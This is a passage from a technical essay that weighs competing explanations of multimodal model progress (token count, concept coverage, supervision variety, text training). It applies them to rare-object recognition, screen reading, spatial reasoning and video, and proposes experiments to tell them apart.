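where $f_i$ is the fall that the account predicts, in percent. Starting from equal weights, coverage rises to 71 percent, supervision variety drops to 24 percent and tokens drop to 6 percent. A forecast for another developer making the same change would then average 11 percent instead of 17. Supervision variety keeps a fair amount of weight because an error of 10 points can't rule out a true effect of zero.

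### Recognising rare things

If the number of tokens matters most, quadrupling an ordinary web crawl should quickly improve recognition of rare objects. The coverage account predicts slow progress from the larger crawl but fast progress from deliberately collecting images of rare objects. If supervision variety matters most, new kinds of questions about familiar objects should help. This last account seems least plausible for recognizing rare objects, because a model cannot learn what a worm snake looks like from a question about a photograph of a dog.

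In ByteDance Seed's species experiment, changing the balance of images greatly improved accuracy on rare species at a fixed token count. That result already justifies giving coverage more than a third of the weight. Experiments by Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues provide weaker support. For their largest model, using ten times as many distinct image-text pairs without increasing the total number of training examples reduced the error on identifying bird species from 39.1 to 36.3 percent, a relative cut of 7 percent, compared with 3 percent on ImageNet. But the error on Caltech 101, a test of 101 object categories, rose from 6.0 to 8.9 percent, so differences on single tests call for caution.

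*From Head to Tail* (2025) reports that items rare in the training data account for most failures on POPE and MME, two sets of test questions about images. Interpreting this requires knowing how many of the questions involve rare items. If most do, rare items would account for most failures even if the model were equally accurate on common ones.

The same analysis measures the frequency of nouns, objects, pairs of objects and question forms separately. Researchers could therefore test the accounts by comparing error rates on rare objects in common question forms with error rates on common objects in rare question forms. Forecasters should give more weight to coverage if the errors are mostly on rare objects, and to supervision variety if they are mostly on rare question forms.

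### Reading documents and screens

Each account has some support. In the July study by Wu and colleagues, tripling the multimodal tokens nearly tripled the score on reading text in photographs. This is consistent with the view that tokens matter, although the extra data also brought new content. Denser captions from Zou and colleagues raised scores on two in-house tests of screen understanding from 28 to 46 percent and from 9 to 19 percent at the same token count. On two tests of document understanding, one score rose and the other fell, each by less than 1.5 points, so the benefit may be specific to screens.

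In *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the case for supervision variety. They generated about 50 million examples of actions on web pages, text, tables, drawings and photographs, such as clicking a cell, dragging across a sentence or tracing an outline. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on these examples, with no earlier training on software screens. More data of any one type soon stopped helping. Adding other types improved performance on those types and gradually on the rest, an effect they call "variety scaling".

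The new types also brought new images, so wider coverage could explain part of this improvement. The trained model completed at least one example of 27 detailed kinds of task, although its synthetic training data covered only 20 kinds. That suggests some transfer to new tasks, but the test has only about six examples of each kind, and one success could be luck.

A further experiment separates knowledge of particular software from the ability to carry out different actions. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on clicking tasks, using screenshots of common applications. Its score rose from 26.3 to 41.5 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items in professional software, but fell from 44.4 to 36.5 on their own test of varied actions. A forecaster could therefore conclude that the model had improved or worsened, depending on the test.

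Training on varied actions may matter more for finishing real tasks. On OSWorld, the test of operating ordinary programs, GPT-5.4 wrote the instruction for each step and a second model chose where to click or drag. The pair completed 42.4 percent of tasks when the second model was the one trained on varied actions, before the extra fine-tuning, and 37.7 percent when it was a model that scored 71.1 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro.

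To adjust the weights given to these accounts, developers could add either more applications or more kinds of action, keeping the number of tokens the same. They would then test familiar actions in unfamiliar applications and unfamiliar actions in familiar applications. If the added actions improved performance on unfamiliar actions, that would favour supervision variety. If the added applications improved performance in unfamiliar applications, that would favour coverage. If ordinary screenshots worked as well as either addition, the token account should gain weight.

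### Spatial reasoning

If concept coverage limits a model, adding images of unfamiliar objects should do little for its spatial reasoning, because words such as "left" and "behind" are already common and most photographs contain several objects in some arrangement. If the number of training tokens is the limit, any additional image-text data should bring steady gains. If the variety of supervision is the limit, gains should come faster from tasks that make the model track positions, such as navigation or stacking blocks.

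Spatial reasoning also depends heavily on training that involves no pictures. In the October study by Wu and colleagues, models trained with every image blanked out still improved about six-sevenths as much on spatial problems written in words as models trained with the images visible.

No image-trained model with up to 590 million active parameters solved a block-stacking problem with five or more blocks. The 874-million-parameter model solved fewer than 1 percent of these problems, and the 3-billion-parameter model solved 17 percent.

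Wu and colleagues also checked how the largest models failed. The model trained with images produced fewer plans that followed the rules but missed the goal (523, against 1,121 for the model trained without images). But it attempted more impossible moves, such as picking up a block with another on top (882 against 427). Training with images may help a model organise a plan without helping it check each step.

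Practice with feedback on illegal moves might correct this, and if it does, supervision variety deserves more weight. A direct test would train all runs on the same set of photographs, adding questions about positions, routes and rearrangements to half the runs and more photographs with ordinary captions to the other half. If the questions improve performance on unfamiliar layouts more than the extra photographs do, supervision variety should get more weight.

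### Video

The difference between token count and coverage is especially large for video. At one frame per second and 64 tokens per frame, an hour of video becomes 230,400 tokens. Sampling four frames per second raises this to 921,600, but most of the additional frames show the same people and objects as their neighbours.

The higher frame rate cuts the data term by 38 percent if every token counts as fresh, but by only about 20 percent if the extra frames are worth no more than repeated passes over the original ones. The coverage account predicts almost no improvement in recognising objects, though the extra frames can show motion that a slower rate misses. The supervision-variety account predicts little gain from more frames and a larger gain from new questions about the order, duration or cause of events.

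The exponent is especially uncertain for this case because Khandelwal and colleagues left long-form video for future work. An informative experiment would compare quadrupling the number of frames from the same videos with adding the same number of frames from new videos. It would need to test object recognition and motion separately, since each could benefit more from a different kind of data. If both sources helped equally on both tests, the weight on tokens should rise. If new videos helped more with object recognition, that would favour coverage.

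### If the gains come mainly from text and reasoning

All three accounts attribute progress to multimodal data. In a fourth account, $X$ is the amount of text used to train the language model. Quadrupling the multimodal tokens then leaves the data term unchanged, while doubling the text cuts it by $1 - 2^{-0.34}$, or 21 percent. If all four accounts get equal weight, quadrupling fresh multimodal tokens cuts the data term by an average of 13 percent instead of 17.

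The accounts imply opposite changes in the data term from Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen3-VL. If vision-language tokens determine the term, it should have risen by 24 percent, or by 8 percent if one counts only the tokens that trained the language model. If text determines it, it should have fallen by 21 percent, because the amount of text used to train the models doubled. Qwen3-VL is the stronger model, which fits the text account better, though other changes between the two models could also explain the improvement.

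Some kinds of text seem more useful than others. Han and colleagues trained 16 language models, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source, and then gave them all the same visual training. The models trained on code, mathematics, academic writing, or texts about art or food scored best on a group of tests that includes counting and spatial judgement.

Earlier text training also helps less with predicting captions than with predicting interleaved documents or plain text. Shukor and colleagues compared multimodal training from scratch with training that started from a language model already trained on more than 2 trillion text tokens. The model trained from scratch caught up on captions in fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens. They estimate that catching up on interleaved documents and plain text could take as many as 1 trillion.

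A forecast based on the data term also misses any gains from longer reasoning. If text and reasoning drive most progress, models should improve quickly on illustrated science problems and on spatial problems they can work through in words, but more slowly at recognising unfamiliar objects and reading blurred print.

Researchers could test this account by keeping the image data and encoder fixed while changing the language model or the time allowed for reasoning. If these changes reproduced most of the improvement between two generations of models, that would support the text account. The test should include pictures whose contents a model can't guess from the question, because otherwise better guessing could be mistaken for better vision.

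### Limits of the illustration

The weakest assumption is that the same exponent applies to every driver. Shukor and colleagues fitted it to tokens and did not measure how coverage grew in longer training runs. If coverage was the real driver but grew only as the square root of the number of tokens, its exponent would have to be 0.68 to produce the observed curve. Multiplying coverage by 1.5 would then cut the term by 24 percent instead of 13. The exponent for supervision variety is even less certain, because the data mixture stayed fixed in each series of runs.

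The illustration also leaves out the size penalty, which could rise as the data becomes more varied. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* kept the text data fixed and made the visual task harder in seven steps, from simple patterns to complex real images. The text and visual tasks helped each other at first, but competition for the model's capacity outweighed this benefit as the visual task became harder. The paper cautions that the steps are not a strict scale of difficulty. Still, adding concepts or tasks may help a large model while making a small one worse, so the same data could justify different weights at different model sizes.

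The predictions for each capability indicate where progress should be faster or slower, but they don't include dates or scores. To forecast those, we would need measurements of how each skill changes as token count, coverage and supervision variety vary separately. A factorial experiment could provide them.
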